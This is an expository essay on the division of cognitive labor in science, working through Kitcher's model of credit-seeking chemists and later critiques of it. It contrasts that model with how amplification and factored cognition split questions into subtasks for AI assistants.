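# Competing research approaches in science and assigned subtasks in amplification

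## Dividing a question among rivals and dividing it into parts

The division of cognitive labor is how a group of people shares the work of finding something out. Philosophers of science mostly use the phrase for cases where different scientists try different ways of answering the same question. In *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg (2010) describes how scientists end up spread over several lines of work without anyone planning it, because they watch what their colleagues are doing and keep an eye on grants and prestige. Some AI researchers have proposed another form for AI systems, in which one person breaks a question into smaller questions, gives them to assistants who do not compete with one another, and puts the answers together. Both arrangements can get further than a single mind working alone, but it is less clear that they protect against the same mistakes.

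### The chemists of 1787

The philosophical discussion goes back to an example in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990). In 1774 nearly every chemist in Europe believed that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston. By 1804 chemists had abandoned this theory for Antoine Lavoisier's "new chemistry", in which burning bodies take up oxygen. Kitcher supposes that the evidence gives each theory a definite degree of support, which all chemists can see. Just before noon on 23 April 1787, phlogiston stands at 0.51 and the new chemistry at 0.49. At noon Lavoisier performs an important experiment that reverses the two figures. Every rational chemist sides with phlogiston until news of the experiment arrives, and then they all switch to the new chemistry.

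No chemist in the story has misread the evidence, but the community has still done badly. At 0.51 to 0.49, either theory could easily turn out to be right, and at any given moment one of them has nobody working on it. Kitcher imagines a planner, a "philosopher-monarch", who can assign scientists to theories. He argues that this planner would want some of the chemists to be a little less clear-headed, so that a few would keep working on the less probable theory. He also has real cases in mind. Joseph Priestley went on defending phlogiston after it had probably become unreasonable. In the 1920s and 1930s, Alexander du Toit kept working on continental drift although geophysicists seemed to have shown that no available force could move the continents. Geologists later accepted drift, and Kitcher thinks the community was better off for having had du Toit, whether or not du Toit was being sensible.

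An obvious reply is that scientists need not work on the theory they believe. All the chemists could think phlogiston slightly more likely while some of them pursued Lavoisier's theory anyway, and the community cares about what they pursue. Kitcher accepts the distinction between belief and pursuit but doubts that it helps a lone truth-seeker, because someone whose only aim is to hold true beliefs herself has no reason to spend years on the theory less likely to be true. The choice starts to make sense once she thinks of herself as a member of a community in which others are already working on the likelier one.

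She might make that choice out of public spirit, but Kitcher more famously suggests that ambition can lead her to it instead. Scientists want credit, meaning the recognition, prizes and posts that come with discoveries. Under the priority rule, the first to make a discovery gets all or nearly all of the credit. A chemist who wants credit may therefore have a reason to leave a crowded line of work for a neglected one, where fewer colleagues are competing for it.

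Blumenthal and Ladyman (2017), in *Theory comparison and choice in chemistry, 1766–1791*, compared the published theories topic by topic and found that the real chemists, unlike those in the story, changed sides gradually. They put the turning point in 1785, judge that the comparison became clearer from 1787 onwards, and call it overwhelmingly favourable to Lavoisier by 1790–1791. Chemists moved over during those same years, though the profession never reached full agreement. Before 1785, opinion was heavily against Lavoisier. Blumenthal (2013), in *Kuhn and the Chemical Revolution*, cites Antoine Fourcroy, one of Lavoisier's young assistants, who testified that Lavoisier was "truly alone in his opinion" from 1777 to 1785.

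This suggests that a community can stay divided for reasons unconnected with prizes, though it does not refute Kitcher, whose story is about what perfectly uniform rationality would lead to. Blumenthal and Ladyman point out that the chemists had different information and preconceptions, and felt different amounts of social pressure. Kitcher himself lists perseverance, personal investment and national loyalty as things that might keep a minority going. So credit is one of several sources of diversity, and an arrangement without credit need not end up with everyone on the same side.

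### One overseer and many assistants

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses a different problem, which is how to train AI systems on tasks too big for a person to judge, such as making economic policy or designing a transit system. The method relies on amplification, in which a person answers harder questions by delegating parts of them to AI assistants. The person picks useful subquestions one at a time, a copy of the AI system answers each, and the person uses these answers to decide on an overall answer. In iterated amplification, the AI system then trains on the results and becomes a better assistant. The overseer is the person, or a model that imitates the person, who splits the question and combines the answers.

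The broader idea behind this is factored cognition, which means solving a hard question by breaking it into small, mostly independent subquestions that can each be answered with little context. The research organisation Ought built a project around it. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes contributors "who don't know the big picture" and offers a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question in a field of physics you have never heard of. You would probably fail. If you could hand up to 100 tasks in that time to fast copies of yourself, each as capable and motivated as you, who reply immediately, you would get a good deal further. You would get further still if each copy had 100 copies of its own.

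Christiano and colleagues give the example of deciding which of two designs for a public transit system is better. The overseer can ask for a comparison of how useful the designs are, a comparison of their total cost, and a search for risks in each. Cost can be split into construction, maintenance and the disruption that building causes, and these parts can be divided further. Each part is a subtask, and its answer helps only when combined with the answers to the other parts. For example, knowing that one design is cheaper to maintain does not settle which is better.

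In the comparison questions, an assistant looks at only one aspect of both designs, and nobody advocates for either design. A city could instead give each design to a team and let the team make it as good as possible. Each worker would then consider every aspect of one design. The two teams would be following different approaches, meaning methods, theories or research programmes that could each answer a question alone. Approaches to the same question are rivals, and the city needs only one of them to succeed, whereas with subtasks it needs all the important ones to come out right.

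### What people divide and who decides

Competing scientists and delegating overseers differ in two ways that are easy to confuse: what people divide, and who decides on the division. People may divide up rival answers to a single question or parts of a single answer. Workers may choose what to work on in response to incentives, or an authority may assign them. Either kind of division can occur with either way of deciding, which gives four combinations.

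| | Workers choose, responding to incentives | An authority assigns the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival approaches to one question** | Laboratories competing for credit | A project leader who funds two designs |
| **Parts of one answer** | Contractors bidding for parts of a job | An amplification tree |

Kitcher is most interested in competing laboratories, but a single project leader who cannot tell which of two designs will work may also decide to pay for both. The engineers' own ambitions then have little to do with how the effort is split. Research funders can be in a similar position. Bedessem (2018), in *The division of cognitive labor*, discusses a model from which Kummerfeld and Zollman conclude that funding agencies should deliberately support some risky projects, because scientists left to themselves tend to crowd onto the safe one. The agency would then be sustaining a rival approach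 that would otherwise have been abandoned, though Bedessem is not convinced that the model identifies the situations in which this is good advice.

Suppose a city has settled on one transit design and invites contractors to bid for the tunnels, the signals and the trains. The firms may compete fiercely over who gets to do each part, and once the city has signed the contracts, one firm digs the tunnels and another wires the signals. The bidders have strong incentives, but none of them proposes a rival approach to the city's transport problem, at least at the level of the whole design.

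The amplification tree (a question, its subquestions, and their subquestions in turn) has neither. Christiano and colleagues count this partly as an advantage. They compare coordinating copies of an AI system with organising a team of people, and note that the overseer has no incentives, politics or conflicting preferences to manage, because each copy has been trained only to solve the problem it receives. In its thought experiment, Ought similarly stipulates that the copies are as motivated as the person they help. Both assumptions are premises of the design, and neither source presents its assumption as something that has been measured.

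Real institutions often combine features from different columns of the table. Kitcher's example is a laboratory director who responds to the incentive of credit, but whose graduate students switch methods when the director does. He thinks some of this "local autocracy" can be useful. In a large community, one scientist who switches to a neglected method may not add enough effort to make it worthwhile, but a whole laboratory can.

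The rows are harder to keep apart than the columns. Bedessem raises a related problem in his main complaint about the philosophical literature, which is that philosophers switch freely between theories, methods, programmes and projects when they describe what their models divide. Suppose the goal is to treat a new bacterial disease. Looking for a vaccine and looking for an antibiotic are rival approaches to that goal. But finding a vaccine is also a goal, with its own rival approaches that target different proteins in the bacterial membrane. Two of those vaccine approaches may both need a better technique for extracting proteins, so developing the technique is a subtask they share. Whether a piece of work is an approach or a subtask depends on the question being asked, so anyone applying the table has to fix the question first.

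Some of the models mix the rows with little explanation. Weisberg uses "approach" for a narrow specification of the research question, the instruments, the methods of analysis and the background theories, so two approaches may address different questions and need not be rivals. Bedessem quotes another modeller, Pöyhönen, whose approaches are "different but complementary", such as synthesising new DNA building blocks and computing how stable they are. Sometimes nobody knows in advance which row applies. Geneticists, neurobiologists and social scientists may offer what look like competing explanations of some human behaviour, but if the behaviour has several kinds of cause, each explanation may be part of the answer, and ending work on a weaker "rival" would lose that part.

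### Hedging and error correction

Rivals can help a community in two largely unrelated ways. The first is hedging, which means pursuing several approaches because any one may fail. The second is error correction, which means finding and removing a mistake in an answer that had seemed acceptable.

Hedging works even if the rivals never communicate. Kitcher describes a community of chemists who all picked the more promising of two methods for working out the structure of a molecule. Only the other method could have succeeded, so they still have not found the structure. Even a very good critic of their X-ray photographs would not have made up for having nobody try the other method.

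Kitcher's mathematical treatment of this case leaves out error correction. He assumes that any answer a method delivers is recognizably correct or incorrect, so his chemists can fail to find an answer but cannot be misled by a wrong one. His treatment of rival theories comes somewhat closer to including error correction. There the community hopes to reach a "conclusive state", in which one theory has overcome its outstanding problems and the other, having had a fair chance, has not. The losing theory's failure is informative, and nobody would have discovered it if everyone had worked on the winner. But Kitcher also assumes that a theory which overcomes all its problems is correct. He calls this assumption very optimistic, and concedes in a footnote that ingenuity can keep a false theory looking plausible. A community in that position needs someone to find the flaw, and the argument that credit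 spreads effort across approaches does not by itself show that credit will lead someone to find it.

The Irish chemist Richard Kirwan tried this in the dispute over phlogiston. He published his *Essay on Phlogiston* in 1787, the year of Kitcher's imaginary experiment. Lavoisier's wife translated it into French and, according to the University of Illinois, Lavoisier or one of his associates added a refutation at the end of each of its thirteen sections. Linda Hall Library's *Richard Kirwan* reports that an English edition of 1789 included the French notes as well. Kirwan gave up phlogiston in 1791. He had claimed that fixed air (carbon dioxide) could form from oxygen and inflammable air (hydrogen), which he identified with phlogiston, but he could not show that this happened. Blumenthal and Ladyman describe the claim as the Achilles' heel of his whole theory.

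It is hard to say how much the refutations contributed. The University of Illinois attributes Kirwan's change of mind to both the annotated translation and the failure over fixed air, and an experiment can fail without criticism from opponents. Supporters of phlogiston also criticized one another. Blumenthal and Ladyman record that Kirwan attacked Henry Cavendish's version of the phlogiston theory as soon as it appeared in 1784. The two men agreed that phlogiston existed but disagreed about nearly everything it did, so they were rivals too. Even so, an assistant given one of Kirwan's thirteen sections as a subtask, with no knowledge of the other twelve, seems unlikely to produce the same kind of objection to the theory as a whole.

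An overseer can ask for criticism, as in the transit example, which includes a search for risks and possible problems. The method also allows an overseer to put the same question to two assistants. But the overseer has to think of doing these things, whereas Lavoisier's circle responded to Kirwan's book without anyone assigning it to them.

Competing laboratories and amplification trees are at opposite corners of the table, so comparing them directly cannot show whether a given loss comes from the missing rivals, the missing incentives, or both. The other corners help separate these causes. If a leader who funds two designs is as well protected against the failure of either one as a competing community would be, then hedging depends on having rivals, and how they came about matters little. If the leader's two teams, on fixed salaries and with nothing to gain from each other's mistakes, let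 errors pass that competing laboratories would have caught, then some error correction depends on incentives. The contractors provide the opposite check, because they have plenty to gain but the city still has only one design.

What an overseer could do about amplification's losses depends on which come from having no rivals and which from having no incentives. An overseer might supply rivals by assigning assistants to that role. Supplying incentives would require assistants who gain something by finding fault with one another, and the overseer would then have to manage the conflicting preferences that Christiano and colleagues were glad to be rid of.

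## How competition for credit spreads scientists across methods

The chemists who all chose the same method for working out their molecule's structure would have done better if some had tried the other method. Kitcher built a small mathematical model to calculate how many should have tried it, and whether the hope of a prize could have led them to.

### Two methods and twenty chemists

Kitcher calls the target the "very important molecule", or VIM. Method I is X-ray crystallography, in which chemists photograph the molecule with X-rays and use the pictures to rule out bonding patterns. Method II is guesswork with tinker-toy models. Everyone in the story agrees that an individual chemist is more likely to find the structure with method I. The story is a thinly disguised version of the search for the structure of DNA. *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg,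 2011) identifies that search as Kitcher's motivating case.

Each method has a return function, which gives the probability that the method will produce the answer when n people work on it. The probability is zero when nobody works on the method. It rises with each extra worker and levels off at a ceiling, since a method may be unable to solve the problem however many people try it. (In a footnote, Kitcher concedes that extra workers can also do harm, for example when a crowd of observers disturbs the organisms they have come to watch.) The first return function he considers is

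P_i(n) = p_i(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p_i is the ceiling for method i, and k measures how quickly the method responds to extra workers. Each new worker adds less than the one before.

Kitcher does not derive this curve, but Bergstrom, Foster and Song's model in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016) gives a rationale for it. They study a different decision, whether to join the race to solve a big problem, and assume that the time a scientist needs to find the solution follows an exponential distribution. This means that past effort brings you no closer, so a chemist who has failed for a year is as likely to succeed tomorrow as she was on her first day. If n equally able chemists search independently, the chance that at least one of them succeeds by a given date is 1 − e^(−kn), where k is larger for an easier problem or a later date. Multiplying this by the probability that the method can work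 at all gives Kitcher's function.

Suppose there are 20 chemists, with p₁ = 0.6, p₂ = 0.3 and k = 0.2. If all of them use crystallography, their chance of finding the structure is 0.589, close to the maximum of 0.6 for that method. The twentieth crystallographer adds only about 0.002 to the community's chance, but would add 0.054 as its only model-builder.

A planner would keep moving chemists to method II until the next move no longer helped. Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, so the community's chance of success is just P₁(n) + P₂(N − n), where N is the total number of chemists. For this return function, the sum is largest when

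n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

With the numbers above, n comes to 11.7, and the community optimum in whole numbers is 12 crystallographers and 8 model-builders. Their chance of success is 0.785.

The formula also implies that a community should divide only when ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. A large workforce (N), a quick response to effort (k) and similar ceilings (p₁ and p₂) all favour dividing. In the example, four chemists should all work on crystallography, but a fifth should build models.

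Time matters too if we interpret k as Bergstrom and colleagues' model suggests. Doubling the time available doubles k, and the best split moves to 11 and 9. The less time a community has, the more of its scientists should work on the more promising method. Kitcher tries to keep time out of the problem by assuming that the methods' chances stay in the same ratio over any period, but this assumption generally fails for exponential searches when the two groups differ in size.

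The assumption that the two methods cannot both succeed is hard to justify here, because photographs and models could lead to the same structure. Kitcher calls the assumption nontrivial but says that dropping it would only complicate the algebra and leave the qualitative conclusions unchanged. That seems right, though the benefit of dividing the chemists shrinks a lot. If the methods succeed or fail independently, a 12–8 split gives 0.654 and the best split, 13–7, gives 0.656. Dividing the chemists still beats the 0.589 they get by staying together, but the most they can gain falls from about 0.20 to about 0.07.

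### What truth-seekers would do

No planner assigns the chemists to methods, so Kitcher asks how they would distribute themselves if each followed a sensible rule of her own. He calls the result the individually rational distribution and considers more than one version of the rule. A chemist who judges the methods on intrinsic merit alone picks crystallography, which has a value of 0.6 against 0.3 for models. A chemist who doesn't know her colleagues' choices and compares what one worker could achieve with each method also picks crystallography, at 0.109 against 0.054. Because all the chemists reason alike, all 20 choose crystallography.

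Telling each chemist what her colleagues are doing does not help if she wants to be using the method that finds the answer, because she then tends to join the larger group. She compares each method's chance of success with herself included, and that chance rises with the number of people using the method. When 19 colleagues are doing crystallography, it has a 0.589 chance with her help and model building has 0.054, so she chooses crystallography. She may even choose the worse method. If 17 colleagues are building models and only 2 are doing crystallography, model building has a 0.292 chance with her help and crystallography has 0.271, so she builds models.

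One could solve the problem by defining a rational scientist as someone who chooses whatever gives the community its best chance. Kitcher accepts that such scientists would avoid the problem, but he regards this as an altruistic ideal of rationality, rather different from those philosophers have traditionally discussed. He wants to know how close "real, imperfectly altruistic people" could get to the optimum.

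### The prize as a lottery

Kitcher imagines a neighbouring country where the chemists are "ruthless egoists" who work on VIM because whoever discovers its structure will win a coveted prize. He assumes that if a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of being the winner. A chemist's chance of winning is therefore the chance that their method succeeds, divided by the number of chemists using it.

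The equal chances also follow from Bergstrom and colleagues' exponential searches. Under the priority rule the first to finish takes the prize, so each of n equally able searchers has a 1/n chance of winning it. If the searchers are unequal, each one's chance is proportional to what they call her scientific capital, which is her ability and the resources she can bring to the problem.

Suppose n chemists are using method I and the other N − n are using method II. A crystallographer gains by switching if

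P₂(N − n + 1) / (N − n + 1) > P₁(n) / n

The "+ 1" counts the crystallographer herself, who becomes a model-builder if she switches. A similar condition applies to a model-builder thinking of switching to crystallography. When neither switch would bring a scientist more credit, the community has reached a credit equilibrium.

If all 20 chemists start with crystallography, the first few have a strong reason to leave. Each chemist starts with a 0.029 chance of the prize, and the first to leave raises hers to 0.054, even though her new method is half as promising. The table shows the community as chemists leave one at a time, with the community optimum in the last row for comparison.

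| Crystallographers and model-builders | Prize chance for each crystallographer | Prize chance for a crystallographer who switches | Community's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 0 | 0.029 | 0.054 | 0.589 |
| 19 and 1 | 0.031 | 0.049 | 0.641 |
| 18 and 2 | 0.032 | 0.045 | 0.683 |
| 17 and 3 | 0.034 | 0.041 | 0.715 |
| 16 and 4 | 0.036 | 0.038 | 0.741 |
| 15 and 5 | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.760 |
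| 12 and 8 | 0.045 | 0.028 | 0.785 |

The movement stops with 15 chemists in crystallography and 5 building models. A sixth chemist who left crystallography would lower her own chance of the prize, and a model-builder who went back would lower hers from 0.038 to 0.036. The community would reach the same split from any starting point, even if everybody began by building models. Although nobody intended to help the community, its chance of success has risen from 0.589 to 0.760, which is 87 per cent of the improvement a planner could have achieved.

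The remaining shortfall arises because what the prize rewards differs from what the community needs. When a sixth chemist leaves crystallography, the community loses about 0.007 from method I and gains 0.020 from method II, so it would benefit from her move. But she compares her own share of each method's prospects, and her share of crystallography's includes both the extra chance her work creates and some of the prize chance the other crystallographers would otherwise have had. Those prospects are high enough that even a share of them attracts more chemists than crystallography can put to good use. The 12–8 optimum would not last among these chemists, since a model-builder could raise her chance of the prize from 0.030 to 0.043 by switching to crystallography.

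Smaller communities do worse. With these numbers, a planner would want a model-builder once there were five chemists, but no credit-seeker would become one until there were ten. In communities of five to nine chemists, credit-seekers therefore make the same choices as truth-seekers.

Kitcher approximates the equilibrium by assuming that the two methods attract workers in proportion to their ceilings, so that n* = p₁N / (p₁ + p₂). This would put 13.3 of the 20 chemists on crystallography, but the approximation requires a large k, and k = 0.2 is too small. When k is large, competition for credit gives nearly the best possible chance of success. At k = 1 the egoists settle at 14 and 6, with a 0.899 chance of success, compared with 0.900 for the best possible split. A few workers are then enough to bring either method close to its ceiling, so the exact numbers hardly matter as long as both methods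 have some workers. Kitcher also points out that the equilibrium is close to the optimum when the two ceilings are nearly equal.

Credit-seeking chemists outperform chemists who each want to be following the right method themselves. They would not outperform altruists who cared about the community's chance of success and had the same information, because those altruists would keep switching until they reached 12 and 8. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, therefore overstates the result by saying that credit-seeking scientists would allocate their efforts better than altruistic ones.

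Kitcher says his thinking owes a good deal to the biologist R. A. Fisher's explanation of sex ratios. Fisher argued that parents who produce more of the rarer sex can expect more grandchildren, which pushes the population back towards balance. Similarly, in the lottery, a neglected method offers better odds to whoever takes it up.

*A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) describes the same mechanism as a tension between two effects of joining a method. As more people join, the total expected reward grows, but each person's share shrinks. The paper describes Kitcher's successful scientists as dividing the reward equally, whereas in Kitcher's own version a single winner takes the prize. The two arrangements are equivalent for scientists who care only about their average reward, because a one-in-fifteen chance of the whole prize is worth as much as a guaranteed fifteenth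 of it. The result therefore depends on scientists being able to expect less from a method as it becomes crowded, not on a single winner taking the whole prize.

### When one deserter is not enough

With the return function used so far, the first worker on a method always adds the most. Kitcher thinks this may be quite unrealistic. A method might make little progress until it has a critical mass of workers, then improve quickly, and then level off. To represent this he uses an S-shaped return function:

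P_i(n) = p_i(3n² − 2n³/kN) / k²N² for n up to kN, and P_i(n) = p_i beyond that

Here k now means the fraction of the community that a method needs to reach its ceiling, so a larger k means a slower method. If k is below a half, the community has enough people to bring both methods to their ceilings and should do so. If k is 1 or more, it should put everyone on the better method. For values of k between these, the best plan can be to leave both methods short of their ceilings. For example, if each method needs 12 of the 20 chemists, a split of 11 and 9 gives 0.841, while putting the full 12 on crystallography gives 0.822.

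When k = 0.25 and the ceilings are the same as before, each method reaches its ceiling with 5 of the 20 chemists. If all 20 work on crystallography, each has a 0.030 chance of the prize, and a chemist who switched to the other method alone would have a 0.031 chance. That gain is tiny, but the second switch is much more attractive once the first has happened, and chemists keep switching until 14 remain in crystallography and 6 use the other method. Both methods then have enough workers to reach their ceilings, so competition for credit gives the community its highest possible chance of success, 0.9.

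With 40 chemists, each method needs 10 workers. A crystallographer's chance of the prize is 0.015. Someone who switched alone would have a chance of only 0.008, because the other method would be far short of critical mass. So nobody switches, and the community's chance of success stays at 0.6 when it could be 0.9. This community is in the same position as the truth-seekers, even though all its members would willingly leave crystallography for a better chance at the prize.

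With the earlier return function, each person who joined a method lowered the prize chance of everyone already using it. The S-shaped function causes trouble because each newcomer raises the prize chance per worker until the method has about three-quarters of the workers it needs. Up to that point, joining early is a disadvantage.

Kitcher describes this as a problem for communities that are too big, but adds that he means communities for which kN is too big. In his formula, the number of workers a method needs grows with the community. If each method still needed only 5 people when the community had 40, a lone deserter would have a 0.031 chance of the prize, against 0.015 for those who stayed, so she would leave. Even when the method needs 10, a lone deserter gains if the community has 72 members or more, because crystallography has become crowded. The community stays with one method because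 the other needs many people before it starts to work, and having more competitors can make switching worthwhile.

Kitcher's laboratory directors matter here because they can move several people at once. In the community of 40, two chemists who move together have a 0.0156 chance each, slightly more than the 0.015 they had before. A third chemist who joins them has a 0.0216 chance, and from then on people move on their own until the split is 27 and 13, which gives the community a 0.9 chance of success. A laboratory of 10 could bring method II to its ceiling alone, giving each member a 0.03 chance, twice what they had as crystallographers.

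So some work in the competitive community is already assigned, and without the directors' authority, scientists might never take up the neglected method, even with the prize on offer.

The director needs little authority in this model, though, and only has to make the two chemists move at the same time. Once they have moved, neither wants to go back, because returning to crystallography would lower her chance from 0.0156 to 0.0154. Two chemists who trusted each other could arrange the move themselves, since both gain. Such an agreement would be harder to reach in larger laboratories and with slower methods, which strengthens Kitcher's case for directors.

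### What the chemists agree on and know

All the chemists in the model have the same estimates of the two methods' prospects, so at the equilibrium those who build models think as poorly of model-building as the crystallographers do. It is surprising that they still divide their labour, since a split is easier to explain when people have different opinions. Viola quotes an objection from the philosopher Alvin Goldman that scientists often do disagree about which method will work, and that this alone might keep them spread out even if they care only about the truth.

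Goldman may well be right about many real communities, including the chemists of Lavoisier's time, who differed in their information and preconceptions. But disagreement doesn't tend to put the right number of people on each method. If 19 of the 20 chemists happen to favour crystallography, their disagreement doesn't encourage any of them to switch, whereas a prize does, because it makes the neglected method more attractive even to people who think it inferior.

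Viola adds that scientists might all agree and be wrong, in which case motives other than the love of truth could save them from disaster. In the example, suppose all 20 chemists believe that crystallography has the 0.6 ceiling and model-building the 0.3, when the reverse is true. If they all do crystallography, their real chance of success is 0.295. If they compete for the prize, 15 still choose crystallography and 5 build models, which raises the real chance to 0.664 even though none of the 5 suspects that the common opinion is wrong.

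Besides agreeing, the chemists need to know the return functions of both methods and the number of colleagues using each to apply the switching condition. Kitcher suggests that they could get a sense of the prospects from how often each method has worked on similar molecules when similar numbers of people tried it. He admits that no real scientist has exact probabilities, but defends them as the same kind of idealisation that philosophers make when they assign numerical degrees of support to theories. In practice, a scientist may only sense that too many people are using one method, or that another is hopeless without a critical mass.

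This is a fair defence of using numbers, but the lottery also depends on scientists knowing reasonably well what their colleagues are doing. In a small field, everyone may know everyone else's project. Muldoon and Weisberg grant that DNA research was small enough for this, but doubt that many other fields are. In their simulations, scientists who can see only their neighbours divide their effort badly.

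The model also leaves out the time and effort of switching methods. Viola objects that even a skilled crystallographer might need a few weeks to prepare her laboratory and read the literature before she could build useful models, and that some methods take months to learn. These delays would matter most near the equilibrium, where chemists gain little by switching. Suppose each chemist would switch only if it raised her chance at the prize by more than 0.005. In the original example, only four chemists would then leave crystallography, and the community of 16 crystallographers and 4 model builders would have a 0.741 chance of success. Viola concludes that it is more efficient to divide scientists among methods when universities train and hire them than to persuade established scientists to switch.

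### A prize for the right answer

Kitcher's model includes hedging across methods but no error correction, because he assumes that everyone can recognise a wrong answer. At the 15–5 equilibrium, the community has a 0.760 chance of success, of which 0.190 is the chance that the model-builders find the structure themselves. They add nothing by noticing that a crystallographer has misread a photograph, because in the model such a mistake could never get into an accepted answer.

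Suppose instead that a wrong structure could pass for the right one. The prize would go to the first convincing structure, so the chemists would choose between methods by how likely each was to produce one. A method that often gave plausible but false results would attract more chemists than it should, because the switching condition would count those results as successes. The condition also includes no reward for a colleague who spends a month checking someone else's work.

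Rivals might still have a reason to check the winner's structure. If the prize committee could withdraw the prize for a wrong structure, exposing the mistake would reopen the race, so all 19 losers would benefit from finding it. Kitcher's lottery has only one draw, so it doesn't allow for this.

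## When credit spreads effort badly

Kitcher's chemists came close to the community optimum by competing for a prize that went entirely to one person. Later work examines whether this is a good prize to offer, and how well Kitcher's result holds when scientists know less than his chemists did or have other uses for their time.

### Why the second success earns nothing

The philosopher Michael Strevens defends the priority rule in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). He treats any system of scientific rewards as a way to allocate effort among research programmes, and argues that the priority rule does this especially well when later successes add little to the benefit of the first. For example, society gains little from a second discovery of a molecule's structure, even though the rule looks harsh on the chemist who did the same work but finished a week later.

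Muldoon and Weisberg describe two of the reward schemes that Strevens compares. Under the scheme he calls Marge, a scientist's reward depends on how much she raises her own project's chance of success. The other, Priority, is the priority rule. Both schemes draw some scientists to the less promising project, but Priority leaves more on the promising one, which Strevens argues is closer to the best distribution. He assumes, as Kitcher does, that scientists choose from a fixed list of projects, know how many colleagues are working on each, and agree about the projects' prospects.

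In Kitcher's example of 20 chemists, if the two methods cannot both succeed, Marge produces the community optimum of 12 crystallographers and 8 model-builders, because a chemist gains by switching methods only when the switch helps the community. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the optimum is 13 and 7, because some of the model-builders' successes would only repeat what the crystallographers had found. Marge still produces 12 and 8 because it rewards those repeated successes too. The priority rule shifts chemists towards crystallography, which is the right direction in this case.

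In this example, the push toward crystallography is much too strong. When both methods may work and the first chemist to finish takes the prize, a model-builder competes with the crystallographers as well as with other model-builders, and the chemists settle at 19 crystallographers and 1 model-builder. Their chance of success is 0.609, compared with 0.654 under Marge and 0.589 if nobody built models. These figures depend on the exponential searches and on the chemists being equally able, so they don't refute Strevens, who may well be right about the direction of the push. But they do suggest that Kitcher's lottery worked so well partly because he assumed that only one method could succeed.

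### Adjusting the prize

A community that dislikes the split could change the rewards. In Kitcher's original lottery, 5 chemists built models, but the community's optimum was 8. If the prize were 50% larger for a structure found with models, 8 chemists would build them.

Treating people unequally can have the same effect. Suppose one crystallographer is no better at the work than her colleagues, but is so famous that if crystallography succeeds, she is seven times as likely as any one of them to get the credit. Her colleagues can expect less credit from crystallography, so more of them leave, and the community again ends up at 12 and 8. Sociologists use the term "Matthew effect" for the tendency to give extra credit to people who already have plenty. According to Bergstrom and colleagues, the computer scientists Kleinberg and Oren showed in 2011 that seemingly unfair credit of this kind can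 support an efficient distribution of scientists. Kleinberg and Oren also showed that in many cases, no available adjustment of the credit system produces an efficient outcome.

Even where an adjustment exists, someone has to find it. In the example, only a bonus of between about 43 and 63 per cent for model-building gives the right split. To find that range, a prize committee would have to know both return functions, and it would then know enough to assign the chemists itself.

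### Entering the race and leaving it

Kitcher's chemists all work on the molecule and only choose how. Bergstrom and colleagues instead let scientists stay out of the race and carry on with their ordinary research. A scientist who enters pays a fixed cost F, for equipment and for learning the techniques, and gives up ordinary work worth x per unit of her scientific capital per unit of time. If V is the value of the prize, d the difficulty of the problem, h her own capital and H the total capital of everyone in the race, her expected gain is

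(V − xd)h / H − F

A scientist enters if her expected net gain is not negative. In one of their examples, three scholars consider deciphering a newly discovered sequence of Palaeolithic symbols. Alice has 10 units of capital, Bob has 5 and Carol has 4, with V = 20, d = 5, x = 1 and F = 4. If Alice and Bob are already working on it, Carol would expect to lose 0.84 by joining them, so she stays out. Alice and Carol could also form a stable pair that keeps Bob out, but Bergstrom and colleagues argue that the pair with more capital is the more plausible outcome. Their model predicts that the scientists with the most capital will work on the big problem and the rest will not.

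Credit may draw more scientists to a problem than society would like, or fewer. It may draw too many because part of the credit each scientist hopes to win would otherwise have gone to someone else, perhaps only slightly later, and society gains little from that. It may draw too few if the field gives little credit for a solution that society badly needs. The priority rule doesn't guarantee that these two errors cancel.

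Credit for partial results can also delay the full solution. Two microbiologists, Daniela and Elton, want to know how a bacterium spread from songbirds to domestic ducks and geese. They must first sequence its genome and then work out the biochemical mechanism. If each stage can be published separately, both do the sequencing, but the second stage offers Elton too little credit for the effort it takes, so he drops out and Daniela finishes alone. If credit comes only with the complete solution, both stay to the end. With the numbers Bergstrom and colleagues use, the expected time to a full solution is 2.44 units when partial results can be published and 2.31 when they can't, even though in the second case each scientist has to do the sequencing even if the other has already finished it.

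They also claim that society is better off without the early publication, with welfare of 55.28 rather than 51.03. But applying their stated formula to their stated inputs seems to give about 45 without publication and 54 with it, because the small gain in speed doesn't make up for keeping both scientists on the whole problem. This doesn't affect the point about speed, which Bergstrom and colleagues note resembles a finding by Boudreau and Lakhani, whose field experiment in computational biology had more participation when people did not disclose intermediate results.

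### What each scientist would have to know

Credit-seekers need a lot of information to spread themselves well. Muldoon and Weisberg tested how much by simulating 500 individual scientists, scattered over a 35-by-35 grid whose opposite edges join. Distance on the grid represents how easily two scientists communicate, and each scientist sees only the choices of colleagues within a certain radius. The scientists choose between two projects with the same maximum chance of success and the same reward, but one is easier, meaning it needs fewer people. They choose one at a time, in random order, for ten rounds. Rewards follow the Marge scheme.

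When everyone can see everyone else, most of the scientists work on the harder project, as they should, because it needs more people. As the radius within which they can see each other shrinks, they move to the easier one. At 12 units or less, most of them work on the easier project, and below 7 units nobody works on the harder one. The scientists don't count colleagues they can't see, so the easier project seems to have fewer people than it does, and each scientist overestimates how much she would add to it.

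A radius of 12 still covers more than a third of the grid, or roughly 185 colleagues. That is more than many researchers could keep track of, so the result doesn't depend on making scientists unusually isolated. But the scientists in the model naively treat the colleagues they see as the whole field. A real scientist might assume that the rest of the field resembles the part she sees. Muldoon and Weisberg reply that this part is a biased sample, because people talk mostly to colleagues with similar interests, and that she would also need to know the size of the field. Conference attendance and society membership give only a rough idea of that size.

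Their other objection is to the return functions, because they doubt that a research programme has an objective chance of success, such as 0.6. Phlogiston chemists had no chance of finding the true principles of chemical reactivity, however many tried, and those who thought that DNA carried heredity were simply right. If the probabilities are the bets scientists are willing to make, there is little reason to expect everyone to make the same bets, particularly when the ideas are new.

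In a second set of simulations, therefore, scientists could see all their colleagues but disagreed about how easy each project was, although their estimates were right on average. Depending on how widely opinions varied, between 1 and 7 per cent of the 500 scientists ended up on the wrong project, rising to nearly 12 per cent when one project was much easier than the other. Large communities put too many people on the easier project, while a community of 50 put too many on the harder one, with about 17 per cent misplaced even when opinions varied least.

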